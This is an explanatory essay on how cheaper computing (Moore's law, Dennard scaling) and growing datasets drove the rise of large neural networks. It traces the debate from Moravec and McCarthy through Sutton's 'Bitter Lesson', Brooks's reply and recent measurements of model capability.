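# How Moore's law and growing datasets shaped the move to very large neural networks

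## Computing power and data from the 1970s to the 2010s

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. LeNet-5, a 1998 network that read handwritten digits, had about 60,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, had about 60 million, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion. Two older trends contributed to this growth. Computing had become steadily cheaper since the mid-twentieth century, and digital text and images were accumulating faster than people could look through them.

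Researchers drew different lessons from the same trends in chips, budgets and datasets. Some concluded that the pace of AI depends more on fast machines than on clever programming. Others cared more about the data, and argued that programs that learn from it would have to replace people analysing it by hand. Around 2020, some laboratories began to plan larger models using formulas that predict how a model improves with size. Other researchers credited most of the progress to better methods rather than hardware.

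### What a neural network is and what training costs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. In a network that sorts photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer gives a score for each category, such as "cat" or "lorry". Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are called the network's parameters. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

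Training begins with random parameters, so the first answers are worthless. The training program runs an example through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. It then works backwards through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation, to find whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for batch after batch of examples, often going through the whole dataset many times.

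These steps involve every parameter, which is why cost grows with size. Take a plain network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Running one example forward takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again. Each multiplication or addition counts as one FLOP (a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a decimal number). That makes about six FLOP per parameter per example, so

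training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × examples × passes through the data.

Training compute is the total number of operations it takes to train a model once. Training a network with a million parameters on a million examples, ten times over, takes about 60 trillion operations (6 × 10¹³ FLOP). Designs that reuse the same parameters at many places in an image need more arithmetic per parameter, but their training compute still rises with the number of parameters and examples. These numbers also tend to rise together, since a bigger network usually needs more examples to learn general patterns instead of memorising its training examples. Training a network with ten times the parameters on ten times the examples takes a hundred times the compute.

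The training compute available to a laboratory equals price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, multiplied by the money it spends on machines and the time the machines run. Better chips raise only price-performance. A laboratory that trains a model with a hundred times more compute than the last one may have waited for chips to improve, or it may have spent a hundred times as much, so the contribution of each has to be measured.

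### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

Price-performance rose for decades largely because chip makers kept fitting more transistors, the tiny switches that do a computer's work, onto each chip. This trend became known as Moore's law after a forecast by Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Moore explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. Past some point, though, a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so more circuits are discarded and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and saw no reason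 why the rate should change much for at least ten years, which would give 65,000 components per circuit by 1975.

Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the forecast, but it came true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the growth into its causes. On the annual-doubling line, the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines on the silicon for about 32, or 640 together, which left a factor of about 100. Moore attributed this to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. This had contributed more than either of the other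 causes, but Moore saw room for at most another fourfold gain from it. He therefore expected the pace to slow by the end of the decade to a doubling every two years.

The two-year version of Moore's law became the standard one. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law describes it as a doubling of the transistors on an integrated circuit every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Getting more transistors for the same money makes computing cheaper, and many writers use "Moore's law" loosely for that steady fall in price. Moore's law, a name coined by the physicist and engineer Carver Mead, is a forecast rather than a law of nature. Chip companies came to treat its schedule as a target that their engineers had to meet, so the forecast became, in the Computer History Museum's phrase, a self-fulfilling prophecy.

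An exponentially growing quantity's doubling time is the time it takes to double. Over any period, the quantity grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings in that period. With a two-year doubling time, it doubles 20 times in 40 years and so grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

The price of computing followed a similar trend. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, charted the speed and cost of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) reported that the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Moore's law in the strict sense cannot explain the first half of that rise, because integrated circuits did not exist until about 1960. Until then, the gains came from relays, vacuum tubes and single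 transistors.

Over such long periods, a small change in the doubling time makes a very large difference. Doubling every 18 months, the figure often quoted for processor performance, gives a factor of about a hundred million over the same 40 years, while Moore's original one-year doubling would give about a trillion. According to ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips*, processor performance rose by a factor of 100,000 in three decades, which is between 16 and 17 doublings, or one about every 22 months.

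### Dennard scaling and its end

Moore's law concerns how many transistors fit on a chip. Whether the chip also runs faster, and whether it overheats, depends on a second regularity, which Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ (the Greek letter kappa), typically about 1.4, and lower its voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council, in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study of why processors had stopped speeding up, set out the consequences:

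- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, about half, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Each one switches κ times faster, a gain of about 40 percent.
- The energy of one switch is proportional to the capacitance (the charge the wire must hold per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by κ and the squared voltage by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, to a little over a third.

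Each square millimetre then holds κ² times as many transistors, which switch κ times as often and use 1/κ³ of the energy per switch, so it gives off the same amount of heat. Every new generation of chips could have twice the transistors and a faster clock, at the same cost, without running hotter. Existing software ran faster on each year's new machines without modification, and the performance of single processors grew by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years.

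Power use was becoming a problem even during this period. Designers had raised clock speeds faster than shrinking transistors alone allowed by dividing each instruction into shorter steps, which used more power. With manufacturing technology held equal, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older i486 but consumed 23 times the power. The physical limit was leakage, because a transistor never switches off completely. The current that leaks through it grows about tenfold each time engineers lower its threshold voltage (the voltage at which it turns on) by 100 millivolts. This leakage was negligible when thresholds were near 800 millivolts. By the early 2000s, after many rounds of shrinking, it accounted for a noticeable share of a chip's power, and engineers nearly stopped lowering the voltage.

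When the voltage no longer falls, the energy of one switch drops only by a factor of κ. The same calculation then gives κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ², so heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation if designers keep raising the clock speed at the same rate. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a processor, and the fastest chips were already close to that limit.

In early 2005, Herb Sutter wrote in *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*, published in the magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, that growth in clock speeds had slowed sharply around the beginning of 2003. On the earlier trend, Intel should have been selling its first 10-gigahertz chips by the time he wrote. Its fastest chip ran at 3.4 gigahertz, and the company had dropped plans for a 4-gigahertz model in autumn 2004. Transistor counts kept rising, so Moore's law in the strict sense still held, but it no longer brought an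 automatic speed-up.

Chip makers used the extra transistors to put more, simpler processors on each chip. The National Research Council gave two reasons for this design. Doubling the transistors in a single processor raised its performance by only about 50 percent, a pattern Intel engineers called Pollack's rule, while two processors side by side can do twice the work of one. Simpler processors also use less energy per instruction. But a program benefits from more processors only if its work is divided into parts that can run at the same time. Most programs in 2005 were not divided this way, and Sutter expected them to gain almost nothing from the added processors.

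Training a neural network is unusually easy to divide among processors. The units of a layer calculate their sums independently of one another, and different processors can handle different examples from the same batch. GPUs (graphics processing units, chips made for drawing images) perform many simple operations at once, which is why neural-network researchers took them up around 2010. The end of Dennard scaling hurt neural networks much less than most software, because they could use the parallel computing that kept getting cheaper. The National Research Council warned, however, that chips with many processors would run into the same power limit within a few years. It thought one promising way out was to design chips for particular applications or algorithms.

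### What a researcher could use

Computing became cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but the computing power behind a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers moved to less expensive machines, according to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998). Moravec compared that level of power to the brainpower of an insect. In the mid-1960s, when American defence money was flowing after the launch of Sputnik, AI researchers had access to supercomputers that cost $10 million. They used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and often personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. The number of machines grew as the price of each one fell.

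These round numbers do not quite cancel. Moravec's doubling times (two years through the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s) imply that price-performance rose about seven thousandfold between 1965 and 1988, while the price of the researcher's machine fell a thousandfold, so the typical AI computer should have become about seven times as powerful. Moravec also believed that a lack of computing power had held back intelligent machines, so a long stall suited his argument. Even with a sevenfold gain, however, researchers received about a thousandth of the industry's improvement in price-performance.

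AI researchers began to get the full benefit of better chips once computer prices could hardly fall any further. Moravec put personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, a doubling time of little more than a year. Training the network with a million parameters, which needs 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, would take nearly two years at 1 MIPS and about a week at 100 MIPS. This assumes that one instruction performs one FLOP, which overstates the speed of the older machines.

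A company with a reason to spend could get far more computing power than most researchers had. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained special-purpose chips that calculated chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about 30,000 times the power of the personal computer on a researcher's desk. Moravec suspected there were similar exceptions in oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where nobody published the details.

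### The growth of datasets

Researchers also worked with less data than existed. In the early 1960s, Nelson Francis and Henry Kučera assembled the Brown Corpus at Brown University. (A corpus is a body of text collected for study.) It was a pioneering sample of English made for computers and contained 1,014,312 words that American publishers had printed in 1961. The compilers drew their samples at random within categories such as the daily press or popular lore, mostly from two libraries in Providence. They found some of the more perishable magazines at a large second-hand shop in New York City, according to ICAME's *Brown Corpus Manual*.

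Collections then grew as the technology for capturing text improved. *The state of the art in corpus linguistics*, written by the linguist Geoffrey Leech around 1991, describes how machines that read printed pages had freed the collections of the 1980s from manual typing. The largest corpora by then held hundreds of millions of words, obtained as a by-product of electronic publishing and word processing. The largest corpus had grown from one million words to almost a billion in thirty years, doubling about every three years, and Leech could imagine a trillion-word corpus before 2021. But companies held nearly all of the largest collections, and copyright law forbade copying a text into a computer without the owner's permission, which often cost money. Leech also doubted that size was everything, since an archive of whatever text happens to be available does not represent a language the way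 a designed sample can.

Around 2000, researchers in language processing were still training on about a million words. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a 2001 Microsoft Research paper by Banko and Brill, reported that the average training corpus at a workshop on "very large corpora" had not grown between 1995 and 2000. By some estimates, the web already held over 500 billion accessible words. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature for an experiment in which programs learned to choose between easily confused words such as "their" and "there". That was a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task.

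Most of the field kept using about a million words because labeled text was expensive to produce. A program that learns grammar from examples needs text in which somebody has marked the right answers, and the standard collection, the Penn Treebank, dated from 1992. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word corpus by hand would take 1.5 million hours, or $15 million at $10 an hour, assuming five seconds for a correct tag and fifteen for a wrong one. Their own task, choosing between words such as "their" and "there", needed no hand labeling because well-edited text already contains the right choice.

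By 2006, Google was no longer limited by the supply of raw text. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, announced that the company had processed 1,024,908,267,229 words from public web pages, reaching the trillion words Leech had projected fifteen years early. Researchers at the time usually built language models based on word-sequence counts from a few billion words at most. Google shared its counts with other researchers on six DVDs, which listed how often each sequence of up to five words occurred and left out sequences that appeared fewer than 40 times. Outside groups could use them to look up how common a phrase was, but could not train a program on the sentences themselves, and few universities had the data centres to process that much text anyway.

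Image collections started later and grew faster. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, has 60,000 small grey images for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, began with 3.2 million photographs and later passed 14 million, and online workers checked each label by hand. Its best-known part, about 1.2 million training photographs for an annual contest, became the standard test for image recognition and was used in the breakthrough of 2012. In 2017 Google researchers described JFT-300M, which had 300 million images. That was too many to check by hand, so software assigned the labels, and the researchers accepted that many would be wrong.

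| Dataset | Date | Size | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | text printed in 1961 | about 1 million words | any researcher |
| Largest commercial corpora | about 1991 | hundreds of millions of words | mostly their owners |
| Banko and Brill's corpus | 2001 | 1 billion words | collected at Microsoft Research |
| Google's word counts | 2006 | counts from about 1 trillion words | licensed researchers, counts only |
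| MNIST | 1998 | 70,000 images | anyone |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 3.2 million images, later over 14 million | researchers |
| JFT-300M | 2017 | 300 million images | Google |

From the Brown Corpus to Google's counts, the size of the largest text collection grew a millionfold in 45 years, doubling about every two and a quarter years, close to the pace of Moore's law. The number of training images grew faster, increasing five thousandfold in the 19 years from MNIST to JFT-300M. Both figures compare record-sized or famous collections and depend heavily on the choice of end points. A researcher using the standard training set for English grammar had about a million words in both 1992 and 2001. JFT-300M stayed inside Google, so in 2017 other laboratories could read how much an image classifier gained from 300 million examples but could not repeat the experiment.

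## The case that computing power sets the pace

Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, blamed AI's slow progress in the 1970s on weak computers, while other AI researchers usually blamed a shortage of ideas. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the machines in AI laboratories had about a millionth of the human brain's computing power. He thought this shortage was distorting the whole field and leading researchers to work on the wrong problems.

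His claim that computing power sets the pace of AI progress is often confused with the stronger claim that computing power is all AI needs. AI may also need new ideas, but computing power still sets the pace if researchers find those ideas fairly quickly once they have enough computing power to try them out.

### The gap between a PDP-10 and a brain

Moravec worked on computer vision, so he began with the eye. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as the pixels of a picture. The brain's visual area is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation on the whole picture, such as bringing out its edges. He therefore supposed that the brain performs a thousand such operations on each picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 operations per second.

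The standard computer in AI laboratories, Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10, ran at about 1 MIPS. A tightly written program needed at least 10 seconds to perform one of these operations on a 256 by 256 pixel picture, and so 160 seconds on a million pixels. Matching the visual system would take 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec lowered this to about 100,000, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

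Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power in bits per second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once per millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 executes one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That is a choice among 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits, which gives 27 million bits per second. Moravec cut this figure to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. The brain is 1.5 million times as powerful as the PDP-10 on the higher figure and 4.7 million times on the lower one, though Moravec wrote "about a million".

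The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out the thousands of connections on each neuron, which may compute on their own, and it is based on every neuron changing a thousand times a second, although most fire far less often. Moravec also reckoned that programs in interpreted Lisp, the usual language of AI, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines, and that circuits rewired for vision would need far fewer. Such errors would move the forecast date less than one might expect. If price-performance rises tenfold every five years, a brain ten times as powerful as Moravec supposed would delay that date by only five years.

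### Why power should come first

Moravec compared AI with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but builders with weak engines needed a nearly perfect wing. With a strong enough engine even a roof shingle flies, and engineers can then improve bad aeroplanes by flying them. Intelligence had also evolved more than once, in octopuses as well as in birds and mammals, so Moravec thought it might be easier to build than people assumed. He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, methods that calculate everything, but lacked the computing power to run them. They instead spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist.

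Moravec's own work shows how limited computing power held research back. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a popular version of the essay, described a vehicle that used a television camera to find its way around obstacles. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures, or hours of computing, to see whether a change had improved it. He could not reasonably try ideas that slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, because each trial would have taken days or weeks. Some of these ideas, such as taking a picture more often than every two feet, needed very little new programming, and he was almost certain they would help.

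The largest scientific computers ran about a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost about twenty times as much ($10 million versus $500,000). Physicists and chemists used them heavily. Moravec thought AI researchers had settled for slower machines partly because they feared that asking for much more computing power would make the field look impractical and cost it funding.

### The forecast for 1986

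To estimate when the missing power would become affordable, Moravec plotted the price of a transistor. It had fallen from $100 around 1950 to $1 in 1960 and to a twentieth of a cent in the pocket calculators of 1976. Counting gains in speed and reliability, he read this as a tenfold fall every five years, or a halving every 18 months. Prices had sometimes dropped much faster, as when transistor radios opened a mass market in the early 1960s. Moravec expected another such drop as manufacturers built small processors into washing machines, televisions and cars, so he assumed a hundredfold fall over the next five years and the usual tenfold fall over the five after that.

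The LSI-11, a small computer from Digital, sold for under $500 in large quantities, and another $500 bought enough memory to make it nearly as capable as a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought a thousand of these machines, but matching a brain required a million of them. Moravec assumed that prices would fall by a factor of 100 × 10 = 1,000, which would be just enough to close that gap by 1986.

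If prices had followed the steady trend and fallen tenfold every five years, a million dollars in 1986 would have bought 100,000 machines, a tenth of what Moravec needed, and he would have had to wait until 1991 for the rest. Even the steady trend was too optimistic for that decade. By the doubling times Moravec later measured, price-performance rose about 64-fold between 1976 and 1986, so the million dollars would have bought about a sixteenth of his target.

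Moravec also had to explain how a million small computers could work on one problem. Wiring each machine to every other would take almost a million connections per machine. He adapted a design by the engineer K. E. Batcher, in which a network of simple comparing circuits sorts all messages by destination machine number. The circuitry per machine grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of machines, so one such sorter for a million machines needs about 105 comparing circuits per machine. Moravec also sketched versions of the programming languages Lisp and Algol that could run many parts of a program at once, and admitted that these were only partly worked out.

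### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was supervising Moravec's doctorate, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that AI's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, but granted that the shortest path might well include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted. These views are compatible, since a slow computer might be able to run an intelligent program even if people needed a fast one to discover how to write it.

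McCarthy called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and proposed a way to check it. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to apply a thousand operations to a million-pixel picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, about nine hours, so anyone who knew a brute-force method of seeing could show that it worked by running it overnight on a single picture.

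Moravec's account of his vehicle only partly answers this good objection. Two days is short for one demonstration but very long for a program still under development. Testing one change on 20 pictures would take 37 days, so a researcher could try about ten changes a year. But this answer means giving up the claim that the solutions were already known, and arguing instead that researchers lacked the computing power for the experiments needed to find them, which is easier to defend.

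The later history of computer vision partly supports both men. The programs that learned to recognise everyday photographs were neural networks trained on labelled examples, a method Moravec's essay had not proposed. They also needed enormous computing power. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have taken a PDP-10 about 15,000 years.

### Moravec's later forecasts

Moravec kept moving his date. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed the successive versions and his reasons for changing them.

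| When he made the forecast | Brain's power, operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | about 1 trillion | $1 million worth of small computers | 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | about 1 trillion | supercomputer, built with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

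He recalled that the first version, a 1974 draft, called for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars over ten years, but the 1976 essay gives a figure of a million dollars. The difference probably comes from the date of purchase. A million machines at $1,000 each would have cost a billion dollars in 1976, and the essay's figure depends on waiting a decade for prices to fall.

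Moravec's estimate for the brain rose because he changed his method. In the mid-1980s he estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations per second to do what the retina does, and scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled it by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got a figure ten times as high. Meanwhile the price of computing had started falling faster, so his predicted date hardly changed.

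Hardware forecasts made since the 1980s have been largely accurate. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10 trillion operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million. In January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia released a $1,999 graphics card that performs about 100 trillion floating-point operations per second, which is Moravec's figure for the whole brain. That speed applies to the simple operations neural networks use, and the card would run other kinds of programs much more slowly.

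But that is the price of running a brain-sized program, and somebody has to produce the program first. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a pseudonymous essayist's list of interview questions, includes a question drafted by a language model about this difference between running and training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and training it took about six operations per parameter for each of about 300 billion words and word fragments, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The graphics card would need a century to do that. Moravec expected human-level machines to arrive when one brain's worth of computing became cheap enough for an individual. Companies have instead built their models on very large clusters, years before anybody could have trained such a model at home.

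### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

If computing power sets the pace, AI should have advanced steadily as computing grew cheaper, but its results between 1960 and 1990 were disappointing. Moravec's explanation was that AI researchers' computers stayed at 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second) for a long time, as researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

Each machine's power stays flat if buyers cut their spending per machine as fast as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a field spends $1 million on one 1-MIPS computer. Ten years later the same computer costs $100,000, and ten research groups buy one each. For the same total spending, the field now has ten times the computing power, but no single program runs any faster. The groups can try ten different ideas, but none can try an idea that needs 10 MIPS.

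Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, traced how AI research came to rely on slow computers. *The Compute Theory of Everything*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, reprints his account at length. In the 1950s, he wrote, a few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. The early reasoning and translation programs disappointed their backers, but after Sputnik the United States kept funding the field moderately in case it suddenly succeeded. Military funding shrank again as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories spent most of the 1970s on ageing PDP-10s. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS machine late in the decade only because Digital donated it. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it, and they bought minicomputers and workstations that were no faster.

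This history makes cause and effect hard to separate. Weak computers may have held back the programs, but by Moravec's own account, researchers had also lost their good computers because their programs were weak. If the field had produced impressive results in 1960, it might have kept its supercomputers. Researchers also gained computing power that the 1 MIPS figure doesn't show. Many people shared a PDP-10, which Moravec estimated in 1976 left each of them about a tenth of its power, while a researcher with a workstation in the late 1980s had the whole machine.

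After 1990 researchers got faster machines, and by 1998 a single AI program could use 500 MIPS. Moravec connected this to a run of successes, including programs that read printed text and vehicles that drove themselves across the country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and at 1 MIPS the proof would have taken nearly five years.

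Moravec concluded from this that AI machines improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence for a law, because nobody had a common measure of AI programs' performance to compare with MIPS, and better statistical methods and larger datasets arrived in the same years.

### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), used a similar history to argue in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who treats the available computing power as fixed can improve a program only by building in knowledge of the subject, which helps at once and is satisfying. But if computing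 power doubles every 18 months, it quadruples during a three-year project and grows a hundredfold in ten years, and a program full of special rules often cannot use the increase. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that can.

**Chess.** Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching very deeply. It tried out possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, and scored the positions it reached. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and Sutton recalled their complaint that "brute force" was neither a general strategy nor how people play. An earlier sign came in 1977, when, as Moravec mentioned the next year, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as any previously used for chess. But Deep Blue also relied on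 human knowledge of the game. Its chips scored positions by thousands of features that IBM's team had chosen, and a grandmaster helped to tune them.

In Go, the same change took another twenty years. A Go player has around 250 legal moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess, so an exhaustive search needs 250 times the computation to look one move further ahead. At 18 months per doubling, that is twelve years of hardware progress. Programmers tried to avoid search by writing in knowledge of the game, an effort Sutton judged irrelevant or worse. The successful programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win, so they did not have to search every line to the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had also studied human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without any and beat that version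 by 100 games to 0. This fits Sutton's lesson very well, but it also shows that faster computers would not have been enough unless somebody had invented a method for turning computing power into better play.

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Many entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) or the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. These models used much more computation and beat the methods based on human knowledge. Over the following decades statistics came to dominate language processing as a whole. Deep learning went further in the same direction, with less built-in knowledge, more computation and very large training sets.

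Early computer vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Neural networks had replaced all of these methods by 2019. According to Sutton, the networks kept only a few built-in assumptions, mainly convolution, in which a network applies the same small set of weights at every place in the image.

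Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated for researchers to write down, and that they should build in only the methods a program needs to discover such things for itself. His essay has obvious limits as evidence. He chose four fields in which general methods had won and did not look for any in which they had failed. Because his rule concerns the long run, a defender can also answer any counterexample by saying that general methods need more time. Commenting on the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) accepted that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asked which problems are enough like search and learning for the rule to hold. Sutton's four cases are not enough to answer that, because researchers eventually found a suitable method for each.

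### Brooks's reply and the case of language models

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that the successes Sutton described still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They also designed the layout of each new network and supplied the huge training sets, since a network needed vastly more examples than a child. Brooks thought researchers should judge a method by all the resources it uses, including human effort and electricity. He added that Moore's law was slowing down and Dennard scaling had ended, so researchers could no longer count on the cheap computation that Sutton had assumed.

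Brooks's example of convolution is weaker than it was. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, a network that lacks most of convolution's built-in assumptions about images. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on the ImageNet contest's images, but better when trained on the far larger JFT-300M dataset. Built-in knowledge therefore helped by making up for a lack of data, and stopped helping once there was enough. His point about cost has held up better, since only a handful of organisations could run an experiment of that size.

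Sutton's bitter lesson is harder to apply to large language models than to chess, because they use enormous computation but also learn almost everything from text that people wrote. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was unsure whether they follow the lesson. He agreed that they are a way of using massive computation, up to the limits of the text on the internet, but he also saw them as a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. Adding that knowledge improves the models and feels good, as hand-writing chess knowledge did in earlier decades. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

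Many people who cite Sutton to justify larger language models would disagree, and his essay gives them some support. A language model learns grammar and geography by a general method, as the essay recommends, rather than from rules its builders write down. Sutton objects to the source of the data, which is limited to what people have written. The two approaches have begun to merge. By 2025 laboratories were taking models trained on human text and training them further by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers and the model can generate as many attempts as the budget allows.

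### Moravec's argument after 2025

*Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025), a year-end letter by a researcher who evaluates AI models, takes up the older argument, names it the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it from Moravec's 1976 essay to Sutton. As a computer vision researcher at Oxford, Albanie had spent months designing networks with carefully chosen built-in assumptions. In early 2021 a simpler system beat his approach because its makers had trained it with far more computation. He thought many senior engineers had changed their minds in a similar way in 2025, when models began to do parts of the engineers' work well. He expected no plateau, since the computing clusters planned for the next few years are much larger than those of 2025.

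Albanie cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the best model, that length rose from about five minutes in early 2024 to almost five hours by late 2025. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks, so progress did not plateau in the year after the letter either. These figures show how fast the models improved, but not how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods. Researchers who have measured algorithmic efficiency credit methods with a large part of the gain.

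Moravec withdrew from public life a few years after 1999 but agreed to an interview in April 2026. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, he thought AI was roughly on the course he had predicted. But he had expected programmers to write advanced AI as a set of modules, one for each ability. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, and Moravec, like most of his colleagues, did not take them seriously. He thought they copied the outward form of a brain that nobody understood, and he was surprised at how quickly they reached the level of ChatGPT. McCarthy had warned in 1976 that the ideas of the day might not be enough, and researchers finally put the computing power to use with neural networks rather than the modules Moravec had expected.

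## The case that data outgrew human analysis

Database researchers came to machine learning by a different route from Moravec and Sutton. In the early 1990s, they were struck more by how much data computers had recorded than by how fast computers had become. NASA expected its planned Earth observation satellites to send back a terabyte (a trillion bytes) of data every day. If a picture takes up 10 kilobytes, that is a hundred million pictures a day, and a person who looked at one every second without sleeping would need more than three years to see a single day's pictures.

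Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, used this problem to argue for automating analysis. They first described how people analysed data at the time. Specialists in a health-care organisation would go through its records every quarter and write a report for the managers. Planetary geologists searched images of planets and asteroids for craters. In both cases, everyone else depended on a few people who knew the data closely. Fayyad and colleagues called this approach slow, expensive and highly subjective.

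Human analysis also breaks down as databases gain more records and more fields, the separate facts stored in each record. By 1996, databases with about a billion records were becoming common in astronomy, and a database for medical diagnosis could have hundreds or even a thousand fields. Nobody can digest millions of records with hundreds of fields each, so Fayyad and colleagues concluded that computers must do at least part of the analysis.

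An analyst who wants to know which fields in a database are related has 45 pairs to check if there are ten fields, and 499,500 if there are a thousand. Many useful patterns involve three or more fields, and the number of those combinations grows even faster.

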